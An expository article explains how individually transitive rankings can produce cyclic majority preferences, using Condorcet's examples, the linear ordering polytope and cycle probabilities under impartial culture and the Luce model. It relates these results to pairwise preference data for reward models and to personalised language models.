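# How transitive individual preferences add up to a cyclic population preference, and how to personalise the result

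## How consistent individuals can form an inconsistent majority

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Much of it relies on comparing options two at a time. Committees do this when they vote on an amendment against the original text, and AI developers do it when they ask people which of two chatbot replies is better and train a language model on the answers. A group can give inconsistent answers even when each member is consistent. A majority can prefer A to B, a majority can prefer B to C, and a majority can prefer C to A, while every member has a consistent ranking of all three.

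This effect is usually called the Condorcet paradox, after the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher who published a worked case in 1785. It is a problem for anyone who must pick one outcome for everybody, because whichever of the three outcomes they pick, a majority would prefer one particular alternative. The group does not have to agree when each person can get a different outcome, as with a language model that adapts its replies to its user. The task is then to find out what each person wants.

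### The terms

A *ranking* is one person's strict order of all the options from best to worst, so ABC means A first, B second and C last. A preference is *transitive* if preferring A to B and B to C always implies preferring A to C. Anyone who chooses according to a fixed ranking has transitive preferences.

For any two options A and B, the *population preference* P(A over B) is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers A to B. If we know people's rankings, it is the total share of people who rank A above B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), which trains language models directly on pairwise preferences, uses the same quantity and requires P(A over B) and P(B over A) to sum to 1. The *majority margin* is the difference between P(A over B) and P(B over A). If 65% prefer A to B, the margin is 30 percentage points in A's favour.

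A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. In Condorcet's own example, as translated by Barnett in *The French Connection* (2020), 23 of 60 voters put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. A wins on first choices, but all of A's supporters prefer C to B and all of B's supporters prefer C to A. C therefore beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, which makes C the Condorcet winner despite having the fewest first choices.

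A *Condorcet cycle* is a loop of options in which a majority prefers each one to the next. Barnett shows how Condorcet built one from the same first-choice totals by changing only the lower places on the ballots. In this cycle, A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. First choices alone therefore do not determine whether a group has a Condorcet winner or a cycle.

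### Counting the majorities

Three people are enough. Let the first rank ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB.

- Between A and B, the first and third people prefer A.
- Between B and C, the first and second prefer B.
- Between C and A, the second and third prefer C.

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a majority of 2/3. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, do the same count with margins. They write each person's preferences as a table, with +1 where the person prefers the row option and −1 where they prefer the column option, and then average the tables. For A against B the three entries are +1, −1 and +1, which average to 1/3. B against C and C against A also average to 1/3. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the averages need not be, because each pair is averaged separately.

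Comparing three options in pairs takes three questions, which have eight possible sets of answers. Six match the six possible rankings of the options, and the other two are loops. A person with a ranking can only give one of the six, but the group's answers come from three separate headcounts, which can produce any of the eight.

The three-person case looks a little like a tie because it is symmetric. The running example has groups of unequal size, with 40% of people ranking ABC, 35% ranking BCA and 25% ranking CAB.

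| Ranking | Share of people | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40% | A | B | A |
| BCA | 35% | B | B | C |
| CAB | 25% | A | C | C |
| Majority | | A, 65% | B, 75% | C, 60% |

The margins are 30, 50 and 20 points, so none of these contests is close. The cycle does require that no option has more than half of the first places, a condition Condorcet had already noticed. An option that most people rank first beats every other option, so it cannot be part of a cycle.

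### Why the majorities do not chain together

The majority that prefers A to B and the majority that prefers B to C consist of partly different people. In the running example, the 65% who prefer A to B are the ABC and CAB people, and the 75% who prefer B to C are the ABC and BCA people. Only the ABC people belong to both majorities, so only they must prefer A to C for their preferences to be transitive. The CAB people prefer A to B but like C best, and the BCA people prefer B to C but like A least. Both groups therefore prefer C to A, and together they make up 60% of the population.

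So everything depends on how large the overlap is. The two shares, 65% and 75%, add up to 140%. Since there are only 100% of people to go round, at least 40% must be in both majorities, and everybody in both prefers A to C. The same reasoning works for any mix of rankings:

P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1

The true share can be higher than this floor. In the running example it is exactly 40%, because everyone belongs to at least one of the two majorities and only those in both prefer A to C. In Condorcet's cycle, the floor is 33 + 42 − 60 = 15 voters, but 25 prefer A to C. Eight of his voters rank CBA and so belong to neither majority, which raises the number in both from 15 to 23. The other two rank BAC, so they prefer A to C without preferring A to B.

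The floor rises above one half once the two shares add up to more than 3/2. For example, if more than 3/4 of people prefer A to B and more than 3/4 prefer B to C, a majority must prefer A to C. Two bare majorities of 51% put the floor at only 2%, and two shares of 2/3, as in the three-person example, put it at 1/3. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) uses a rearranged form of the bound, called the "triangle inequality", and gives the example of two 90% shares, which require the third to be at least 80%. The same inequality also limits how strong a cycle can be.

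### The same cycle with scores

It might seem that rankings are the problem, and that the loop would go away if people could put numbers on how good each option is. An appendix (C.2) to the paper by Munos and colleagues contains a version with numbers. Three equally likely people, z1 to z3, score three responses, y1 to y3:

| Person | y1 | y2 | y3 | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | y3, y1, y2 |
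| z2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | y2, y3, y1 |
| z3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | y1, y2, y3 |

Two of the three people score y1 above y2, two score y2 above y3, and two score y3 above y1. If we write A, B and C for y1, y2 and y3, these are the same CAB, BCA and ABC people as before. Pairwise shares depend only on which score is higher, not by how much. All three responses happen to average 5. If z3's score for y1 went from 9 to 90, y1 would have by far the highest average, but every pairwise share would still be 2/3.

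The same nine numbers also give a different kind of loop, which the paper compares to a classic puzzle about dice. Suppose one policy (a rule that picks responses at random with given probabilities) draws from 2, 4 and 9, a second from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7, and the higher number wins. The first policy then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. This happens even with a single judge who always prefers the higher number. The loop comes from randomness in the options, so a cycle among randomising policies does not prove that people disagree.

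Section 3.2 of the paper has another three-way example, which is easily confused with the one in the appendix. It has three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type has a preference of exactly 1/2 on the other two pairs. If a type is one person and 1/2 means indifference, then the type 1 person is indifferent between y2 and y3 and between y3 and y1, but prefers y2 to y1. No set of scores can represent these preferences, because the two ties would make y2 and y1 equal as well. A population with equal numbers of each type does have a cycle, with a 2/3 majority on each pair. But its members have intransitive indifference, so the example does not show that people with transitive preferences can produce a cycle.

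Treating each type as a group of people repairs the example. Half of type 1 could rank y3, y2, y1 and the other half y2, y1, y3, which gives the stated probabilities exactly. If the other two types split in the same way, the population has three rankings, each held by a third of the people, as in the ordinary three-person cycle.

### Cycles that have other causes

The mechanism above works even if nobody is confused. Some people may be, though, and a loop in a set of answers can have causes that call for quite different remedies.

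A preference cycle can arise within a single person's choices. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that utility theory cannot describe many people's economic preferences even approximately, because utility requires transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, gave a sensible-looking rule that produces such cycles. An employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are noisy, so if two applicants differ by less than 3 points, she chooses the more experienced one. Otherwise she chooses the higher scorer. Suppose A scores 2 points more than B, and B scores 2 points more than C, but C has the most experience and A the least. She prefers C to B and B to A because of their experience, but she prefers A to C because their scores differ by 4 points.

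Tversky then looked for people who choose like this by screening 18 Harvard undergraduates with gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize. He kept the eight whose first answers leaned towards the pattern, and had each of them compare every pair of five gambles 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six of the eight broke transitivity in their most frequent choices, five of them significantly by his test. When he asked one subject whether this way of choosing might lead to intransitivity, the subject replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." Tversky selected these people to test whether an experimenter could produce reliable cycles at all, so his results don't show how common cycles are. By his account, earlier preference experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of transitivity.

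This evidence has a limitation, because a person's most frequent choices are themselves majority votes, taken over occasions instead of people. Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an academic adviser who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to where she is teaching. Her order of preference is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her preferences are consistent on each day, but her pooled choices form a cycle in which she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time.

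A better test is the overlap bound, which must hold if each choice comes from some ranking, even one that changes from day to day. Tversky's first subject chose gamble *a* over *c* 70% of the time and *c* over *e* 60% of the time, so *a* should have beaten *e* at least 30% of the time, but it did so only 15% of the time. This suggests intransitivity, though with 20 choices per pair some violations of the bound will occur by chance. When Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed 107 data sets that pool answers across participants, 12 fell outside the limits, but only four did so significantly, about as many as false positives alone would produce.

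Whether individuals have truly intransitive preferences remains unsettled. Birnbaum (2021) put each choice problem to 22 people 60 times, estimated their error rates, and still found significant evidence of intransitive patterns in seven of them. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times to separate preference from noise in two data sets, and concluded that a substantial proportion of the violations were genuine. The answer matters less for group cycles, which can arise even when every individual's preferences are transitive.

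Errors in people's answers have almost the opposite effect to disagreement, because they can make individuals look cyclic while the majority preference stays transitive. Suppose everybody ranks ABC but gives the wrong answer to one question in ten, independently each time. Then 9% of them will record three answers that form a loop, but the group will still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C by 90% each. In the running example, the same error rate would only change the shares from 65%, 75% and 60% to 62%, 70% and 58%, and collecting more data would not remove the cycle. In small samples, chance alone can easily produce a majority cycle when the true shares are near one half, and collecting more answers does help in that case.

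Finally, a system may be unable to tell people apart. If it has only the pooled answers, its best prediction for any user in the running example is a 65% chance of preferring A to B, 75% for B to C and 60% for C to A. Every user's preferences are transitive, although these numbers look cyclic when read as a description of one person. Information about the user removes this uncertainty without changing the population's shares. Even a little information can remove the cycle. Among people known not to rank C first, 53% prefer A to B, all prefer B to C, and 53% prefer A to C. Ma and colleagues estimate preferences separately for each context, which can include a user group, but a group that shares a language or a task can still contain people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB.

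## Which majority patterns a mix of rankings can produce

A mix of rankings lists each ranking and the share of people who hold it. Calculating the population preference for every pair of options turns the mix into a table of pairwise probabilities. This raises the questions of which tables a mix can produce and whether the mix can be recovered from the table alone. The table is much smaller than the mix, since three options have six possible rankings and three pairs, and eight options have 40,320 rankings and only 28 pairs.

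### Every pattern of winners is possible

*A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* (McGarvey, 1953) proves that voters with transitive preferences can produce any pattern of pairwise majority winners, however many cycles it contains. The theorem covers only which option wins each pair, not the size of the majority.

The proof adds voters two at a time. To make A beat B, add one voter who ranks A first, B second and the other options below them in any order. Add a second voter who ranks those other options first, in reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both voters prefer A to B, but they disagree about every other pair, because the second voter reverses the other options and puts them above A and B. Together they add two votes for A over B and leave every other margin unchanged. Repeating this for every pair, with the desired winner in A's place, gives the whole pattern. A pair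 that should tie needs no voters.

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so at two voters per pair, n(n − 1) voters are enough. For the loop in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the six voters' rankings are ABC and CAB for the first step, BCA and ABC for the second, and CAB and BCA for the third. This is the three-person cycle with each voter counted twice.

Giving the pairs of voters different weights also controls the margins. The running example has margins of 30, 50 and 20 points. We can reproduce them by dividing 30% of people equally between ABC and CAB, 50% equally between BCA and ABC, and 20% equally between CAB and BCA. The totals are 40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB, as in the running example. The method can produce any table whose margins, ignoring their direction, add up to no more than 100 points.

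### How many voters it takes

McGarvey's method uses 9,900 voters for 100 options because each pair of voters settles only one comparison. Stearns showed in 1959 that n + 2 voters are enough for n options, or 102 here. Erdös and Moser, in *On the Representation of Directed Graphs as Unions of Orderings*, made each pair of voters settle many comparisons at once. Both voters rank every option in an upper group above every option in a lower group, but the second voter reverses the first voter's order within each group. Their votes agree on every comparison between the groups and cancel out within them. By splitting a pattern into blocks like this, Erdös and Moser reduced the number of voters to a constant times n/log n.

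A counting argument shows that this is about as good as possible. There are n! ways to rank n options, so m voters can fill in their ballots in (n!)^m ways. Each pair can end in a win, a loss or a tie, so there are 3^(n(n−1)/2) patterns. If m voters can produce all of them, (n!)^m must be at least that large. For 100 options, this requires at least 15 voters. Stearns proved that more than 0.55·n/log n voters are needed when n is large, according to *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017).

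A small group of voters therefore can't produce every majority pattern. Leaving ties aside, three voters can produce every pattern on seven options but not every pattern on eight. The smallest number of options at which five voters can't produce every pattern is still unknown. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan (2026), in *Tournaments determined by three and five voters*, put it between 12 and 38, and report that a companion paper narrows this to between 13 and 22. Previously, the smallest specific pattern that five voters were known to be unable to produce had over 600 million options.

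A population of thousands has more than enough people for any agenda of ordinary length. What limits it is the size of the majorities.

### How strong a cycle can be

Each person's ranking disagrees with at least one step of any loop. The table shows which steps each ranking agrees with in the loop from A to B to C and back to A.

| Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A | Steps agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
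| ABC | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| BCA | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| CAB | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| ACB | yes | no | no | 1 |
| BAC | no | yes | no | 1 |
| CBA | no | no | yes | 1 |

Since everybody agrees with either one or two steps, the population average must lie between one and two:

1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

These are the triangle inequalities. The upper one is the overlap bound from the previous section, rearranged, and the lower one is the same bound for the loop in the opposite direction. All three shares can equal 2/3, but they can't all exceed 2/3, because they would then sum to more than 2. One share can exceed 2/3 if another is below 2/3, as with the 75% in the running example.

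Longer loops can have larger majorities at every step. With n options in a loop, a ranking can agree with at most n − 1 of the steps, since agreeing with all of them would put an option above itself. The shares of people who agree with each step therefore add up to at most n − 1, so they can't all exceed (n − 1)/n. The shares reach this limit when n equally large groups each start their ranking at a different option and continue round the loop. With four options, the groups rank ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, and each step has a 75% majority. With ten options, each step has a 90% majority.

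This is consistent with the limit of 2/3 because the comparisons across the loop are weaker. In the four-option case, A ties with C and B ties with D. In the ten-option case, with the options numbered round the loop, option 1 beats 4 with 70%, 4 beats 7 with 70%, and 7 beats 1 with 60%, which adds up to exactly 2. If a pattern has no ties, any long loop contains a loop of three, because a comparison across the loop creates a shorter loop whichever way it goes. So any pattern with a cycle and no ties has at least one majority no larger than 2/3.

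With many options, the weakest majority is usually much closer to one half. Alon proved in *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* that for any pattern of majorities among n options, some mix of rankings gives every majority a margin of at least 1/(16√n). For 100 options this guarantees about 0.6 percentage points, compared with 0.02 from McGarvey's construction. Alon also proved that for almost all patterns the best possible margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. To see why, suppose we choose the winner of each pair by tossing a coin. Even the best single ranking will then agree with only slightly more than half of the results. A population's agreement is the average of its members' agreement, so it can't be any higher.

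### The shape of the reachable set

For three options, we can plot P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over A) as the coordinates of a point in a cube with sides of length 1. Six of the cube's eight corners represent the rankings, and the other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), represent the two loops.

Mixing rankings means averaging their corners, so the reachable tables fill the solid whose corners are the six rankings. This solid is the cube with two opposite corners cut off. One cut passes through ABC, BCA and CAB, where the coordinates sum to 2, and the other passes through ACB, BAC and CBA, where they sum to 1. The cuts create no new corners, so the triangle inequalities and the bounds of 0 and 1 on each share describe the solid completely. The triangle inequalities exclude most of the strong cycles. Only a sixth, by volume, of the points where all three shares exceed one half are reachable.

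The set of reachable tables is called the *linear ordering polytope*. A polytope is a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues, 2017) defines this one as the set of all averages of the points that represent rankings. Each flat side corresponds to one inequality that a reachable table must satisfy. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) lists the number of sides. The last column below counts the sides that come from the triangle inequalities and the 0-to-1 limits.

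| Options | Sides in total | Sides from the simple inequalities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 40 | 40 |
| 6 | 910 | 70 |
| 7 | 87,472 | 112 |
| 8 | at least 488,602,996 | 168 |

The triangle inequalities are therefore enough for up to five options. They already imply the limits on longer loops. For example, we get the limit on a loop of four by drawing a diagonal and adding the inequalities for the two triangles.

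With six options, satisfying the triangle inequalities no longer guarantees that a mix of rankings can produce the table. Suppose everybody prefers X to both B and C, Y to both A and C, and Z to both A and B, and all other pairs split evenly. Every set of three options in this table satisfies the triangle inequalities. But nobody can prefer both A to X and B to Y, because they would then prefer A to X, X to B, B to Y and Y to A. Likewise, nobody can combine either of these preferences with preferring C to Z. Each person can therefore hold at most one of the three preferences, so their shares can't add up to more than 100%. In the table each share is 50%, which adds up to 150%, so no mix of rankings can produce it.

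Nobody expects to find a manageable list of inequalities for every number of options n. Doignon and Rexhep explain why using the problem of finding the ranking that disagrees least, pair by pair, with a given set of votes, which amounts to minimising a weighted sum of the coordinates over the polytope. This problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for a huge class of problems that seem to have none. If the number of inequalities grew only as fast as some power of n, such a method would exist and P would equal NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

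A particular table can still be checked without the full list. Davis-Stober and colleagues describe the polytope as a projection of a simpler one with more dimensions, made from flows through a network. Each ranking is a route through the network that starts with no options and adds them one at a time, from best to worst. A mix of rankings is then a flow of people along these routes, and P(A over B) is the share of people whose route adds A before B. For eight options the network has 1,024 links, and the only inequalities needed are that no link has a negative flow. The number of links still more than doubles with each added option.

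### Working back from the table to the people

Suppose half of a population ranks ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair of options then splits the population evenly. The same happens if half rank BAC and half rank CAB. The two populations have the same table of pairwise preferences, even though everybody's middle option is B in the first and A in the second.

We can use this to change other populations without changing their pairwise tables. In Condorcet's 60-voter cycle from the previous section, 23 voters rank ABC, 17 rank BCA, 10 rank CAB, 8 rank CBA and 2 rank BAC. If we replace eight ABC voters and all eight CBA voters with eight BAC and eight CAB voters, all three majorities stay the same size. But A now has 15 first places instead of 23, and B has 27 instead of 19. A voting rule that counts first choices would elect A in the original population and B in the new one, so the pairwise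 table doesn't determine who has the most first choices.

The running example is one of the exceptions. Its shares of 65%, 75% and 60% add up to exactly 2, so everybody must agree with exactly two steps of the loop, and the only possible rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. Only the ABC people reject C over A, so they are 100 − 60 = 40% of the population. The BCA people are the 35% who reject A over B, and the CAB people are the 25% who reject B over C. If the sum is slightly below 2, more than one mix is possible, but the range is small. With shares of 62%, 70% and 58%, exactly 10% of people must hold one of the other three rankings, and the ABC share is between 32% and 42%.

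With more options, the table also doesn't show how preferences are connected. Suppose half of the people rank ABCD and half rank BADC. Everyone who prefers A to B then also prefers C to D. If half rank ABDC and half rank BACD, everyone who prefers A to B prefers D to C. Both populations have the same pairwise table, so we can't determine from the table whether learning one of a person's preferences would help predict another.

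Choices from larger sets can distinguish some mixes of rankings that pairwise choices can't. When A, B and C are on offer, nobody in the half-ABC, half-CBA population picks B, while half of the half-BAC, half-CAB population does. Larger sets don't help with the four-option populations above, which make the same choices equally often from every set. In *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*, Doignon and Saito (2022) identify which rankings are neighbouring corners of the set of possible choice frequencies. If two rankings are neighbours, choices from all the sets are enough to recover any mix of the two. Statistical methods that estimate a mix from pairwise data alone have to add assumptions about the rankings.

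### Testing transitivity with the inequalities

Regenwetter and colleagues used the same inequalities to test whether one person's repeated choices are transitive. If each choice comes from some ranking, the choice frequencies must lie inside the polytope. Tversky had instead tested weak stochastic transitivity, which requires a person's majority choices to be transitive. The adviser from the previous section fails Tversky's test, although her preferences are consistent every day. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time passes it, although the overlap bound rules out these frequencies.

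The geometry limited how many options the experiments could include. Regenwetter and colleagues tested sets of five options, as Tversky had, and for five options the triangle inequalities are a complete test. In a later study that allowed for people who can't tell similar options apart, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober used only four options, because nobody had a full list of inequalities for more. Sampling error can also push observed frequencies outside the polytope even when the true ones are inside or on its boundary, so Regenwetter and colleagues used a test that allows for this in the reanalysis described in the previous section.

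Passing the test doesn't show that a person is transitive, though. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) describes an imaginary person who answers all three questions in each of 100 sessions. In 66 sessions they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 they have the opposite loop. Every session is intransitive, but each of the three preferences A over B, B over C and C over A has a 66% share, which satisfies the triangle inequalities. In the cube, mixing the two loops gives a point on the line between the two missing corners, and the middle third of this line lies inside the polytope.

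Birnbaum also objects that the test assumes a person's choices are independent of one another, without checking. He illustrates this with made-up data from 200 sessions, in which the three shares are 79.5%, 60% and 40.5%. These add up to 1.8, so they pass the test. But the combinations of answers within each session clearly show that the choices are not independent. They almost perfectly match a model in which the person truly has the intransitive loop in 66% of sessions and the ranking ACB in the rest, with errors in about a fifth of the answers.

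Birnbaum's own model assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a session and that errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a changed answer to a repeated question in the same session must be a mistake, so repeating questions gives an estimate of the error rate. The model needs more data than a table of frequencies, including repeated questions and a record of which answers came from the same session. Birnbaum still agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity was weak at the time. Ten years later, he found the clearer violations described in the previous section.

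His first objection also applies to populations. The running example has a unique solution only if everybody has a ranking. Suppose instead that 50% of people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, 25% have the opposite loop, 15% rank ABC and 10% rank BCA. The shares are still 65%, 75% and 60%, but three quarters of the people have intransitive preferences. If each person answers only one question, the data can't distinguish this population from the original one, but asking the same people about all three pairs would distinguish them.

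## How often cycles occur and what prevents them

Whether a population has a cycle depends on its mix of rankings, so estimating how common cycles are requires assuming which mixes are likely. The usual benchmark is *impartial culture*, in which each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. This model is easy to calculate with and provides a baseline for real data, though it is not a realistic account of how people form opinions.

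### When all rankings are equally likely

Three voters can each hold any of the six rankings of A, B and C, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. In a cycle where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each win needs two votes, so the cycle needs six in total. A ranking agrees with at most two of these wins, so every voter must supply two votes. This requires one ABC voter, one BCA voter and one CAB voter, who can come in six orders. The opposite cycle requires one ACB voter, one CBA voter and one BAC voter, again in six orders. Cycles therefore occur in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%.

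More voters raise this to a limit of about 8.8%. If the three majorities were independent coin tosses, two of the eight possible results would be loops, which is 25%. But someone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C only a third of the time, so the margins on those two steps have a correlation of −1/3. With many voters the margins follow a normal distribution, and the probability that all three point the same way round is

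1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

The majorities in these cycles are close to ties. Under impartial culture, the population as a whole splits evenly on every pair, so majorities arise only from chance imbalances among the voters. With a million voters, a typical margin is about 0.1 percentage points, so a slight shared leaning towards one option would outweigh it.

Adding options makes a Condorcet winner less likely. In simulations with 25 voters, no option beat all the others in 8.4% of elections with three options, 24.2% with five and 47.5% with ten. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* proves that, for very large electorates, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls with every added option and tends to zero.

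### A few people and a long list

*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) considers a few friends choosing a holiday rental from a long list. For three friends and n rentals, the chance under impartial culture that some rental beats all the others is approximately 2.78/√n, or about 28% for 100 rentals and 2.8% for 10,000.

The square root comes from a rough calculation. Suppose a rental is in the top fraction x of all three friends' lists. About a fraction x² of the other rentals will be above it on any two given lists. To beat every other rental, it therefore needs n·x² to be no more than about 1, which makes x about 1/√n. The chance of being that high on all three lists is about x³, or n^(−3/2). Any of the n rentals could do this, so the probability that one of them beats all the others is about n^(−1/2). Sauermann proves that for any fixed odd number of voters, 2k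 − 1, this probability shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/k), which gets closer to 1/n as k grows.

The worst case is a population split equally between the n rotations of a single ranking, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. William Gehrlein, who wrote a book on the paradox, argued that the worst case was impartial culture, which has no agreement in it, but Sauermann proves him wrong. Three voters drawn from the equally split population have a Condorcet winner only if at least two of them share a ranking, which has probability (3n − 2)/n². For three options, that leaves a 22% chance of a cycle, four times the impartial culture figure. For 100 options, the chance of a winner is only 3%.

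The running example is close to this worst case. Three people drawn from its population form a cycle 21% of the time, and a large sample almost always does. So people who disagree in the right pattern can produce cycles among three options far more often than the 8.8% expected from people who answer at random.

### Many responses to one prompt

A language model can write thousands of different responses to a prompt, so results about long lists seem to apply to it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*) studies a small group of labellers who each rank n responses. It uses the *Luce model*, which gives each response a positive weight. A labeller picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then repeats the process with the remaining responses. Equal weights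 give impartial culture. The weights may differ, but they must stay between two fixed positive limits as n grows.

For three or more labellers, Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁·e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labellers and the limits on the weights. They also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks at the same rate as in Sauermann's theorem, apart from logarithmic factors.

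The probability of a cycle approaches 1 this quickly because a long list contains so many groups of three that could form one. For example, 100 responses can be split into 33 separate groups of three, with one left over. With three equally weighted labellers, each group has a 1/18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that none does is (17/18)^33, or about 15%. With 300 responses, which make 100 groups, it is about 0.3%. The chance of having no cycle at all is even lower, because 100 responses contain 161,700 possible groups of three and this calculation counts only 33 of them.

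Most of these cycles are irrelevant to choosing the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them with majorities of 53%, 52% and 51%. A reward model can't match every majority in the cycle because it gives each response a single score, but the cycle doesn't prevent picking the fourth response. With three labellers, 100 responses and equal weights, the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least 85%, but the chance that one response beats all the others is still over 25%.

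Searching widely also turns up cycles in other kinds of data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy and running time as voters that rank language models. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, the paper checks every set of three measures, out of six, for a cycle among any three models. It finds at least one cycle in 51 subjects.

The result about Condorcet winners is the more serious of the two because it concerns the top of the list. But it depends heavily on the small number of labellers. Under the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which each option has a score and the probability of preferring one option to another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores.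 If the weights differ, the response with the largest weight beats every other in the population, and there are no cycles. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of labellers about an ever longer list.

For example, if A, B and C have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then 60% of the population prefer A to B, 67% prefer B to C and 75% prefer A to C. The majority preferences of three randomly chosen labellers form a cycle one time in 30, but with 1,001 labellers the chance is negligible.

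A strong favourite can lose for the same reason. Suppose one response has nine times the weight of each of its 99 rivals, so that 90% of people prefer it to any given rival. With three labellers, each rival has a 2.8% chance of winning at least two votes against it, so on average nearly three of the 99 will beat it. Asking 100 more people would almost certainly fix this.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, in the sense that no reward model can match every majority within a small panel. But a Bradley-Terry reward model would exactly reproduce every pairwise share in the population from which their model draws the panel. Their theorem requires the number of responses to grow, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) misdescribes it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. If the list of responses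 is fixed and their weights differ, adding annotators makes cycles disappear. Liu and colleagues caution that labellers usually rank only a few responses.

A cycle like the one in the running example, however, remains no matter how many people we ask. Whether real populations have such cycles depends on how people's rankings are related to each other.

### Preferences that rule out cycles

The best-known condition is that preferences are *single-peaked*, an idea that McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, trace to the economist Duncan Black. The options must fit on a line in the same order for everybody. Each person has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Preferences about the length of a reply might work like this.

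If we line up an odd number of people with single-peaked preferences by their favourites, the middle person's favourite, M, is the Condorcet winner. The middle person and everyone to their left form a majority, and they all prefer M to any option on its right because their favourites are M or to its left. The same argument works in the other direction. Preferences stay single-peaked when we remove options, so every smaller set of options also has a Condorcet winner, and no three options can form a cycle.

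Suppose A, B and C in the running example are a short, a medium and a long reply. People who rank them ABC or BCA fit the pattern, but the 25% who rank them CAB don't, because they like long replies best and medium ones least. If they all ranked them CBA instead, B would beat A by 60% to 40% and C by 75% to 25%, so there would be no cycle. The cycle would remain only if more than 10% of the population kept the ranking CAB.

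Amartya Sen proposed a more general condition in 1966, called *value restriction*. For any three options, everybody must agree that a particular one is not the best, or not the second best, or not the worst. Single-peaked preferences satisfy it because nobody ranks the middle option of the three last.

Value restriction prevents cycles because any two majorities overlap, so a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A requires at least one person with each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Together, these rankings put every option in every position, which value restriction rules out. Conversely, any set of rankings that violates value restriction contains either these three or the three for the opposite loop, and dividing people equally among those three produces a cycle. A weaker condition that still prevents cycles would therefore have to depend on how many people hold each ranking.

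We can also put the people on a line instead of the options. Preferences are *single-crossing* if, for every pair of options, everyone who prefers one is at one end of the line and everyone who prefers the other is at the other end. For example, if people lean towards lower taxes as their income rises, the supporters of the lower of any two tax rates will be at the richer end. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle is on the majority side of every pair, so the majority preference is that person's ranking. The rankings ABC, ACB, CAB and CBA are single-crossing in that order, but they are not single-peaked, because each option comes last in at least one of them. The three rankings in the running example are not single-crossing in any order, because each disagrees with both of the others on one pair and so can't be in the middle.

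### Why two dimensions bring cycles back

These conditions become hard to satisfy when options differ in more than one way. For example, options might be points on a flat surface, with each person preferring options closer to their ideal point. If three people's ideal points are at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, and options A, B and C are at 1, 9 and 5, the person at 12 ranks them ABC, the person at 4 ranks them CAB and the person at 8 ranks them BCA. All three use the same simple rule, but their majority preference is cyclic.

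If every point on the surface is an option, these three people have no Condorcet winner. Their ideal points form a triangle, and any point is off the line through at least one of its sides. Moving the point straight towards that line brings it closer to the ideals at both ends of the side, so two of the three people always prefer some other point. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that an unbeaten point generally requires a balance in which one person's ideal is at the point and the others' ideals pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Moving one of the paired ideals slightly sideways breaks this balance.

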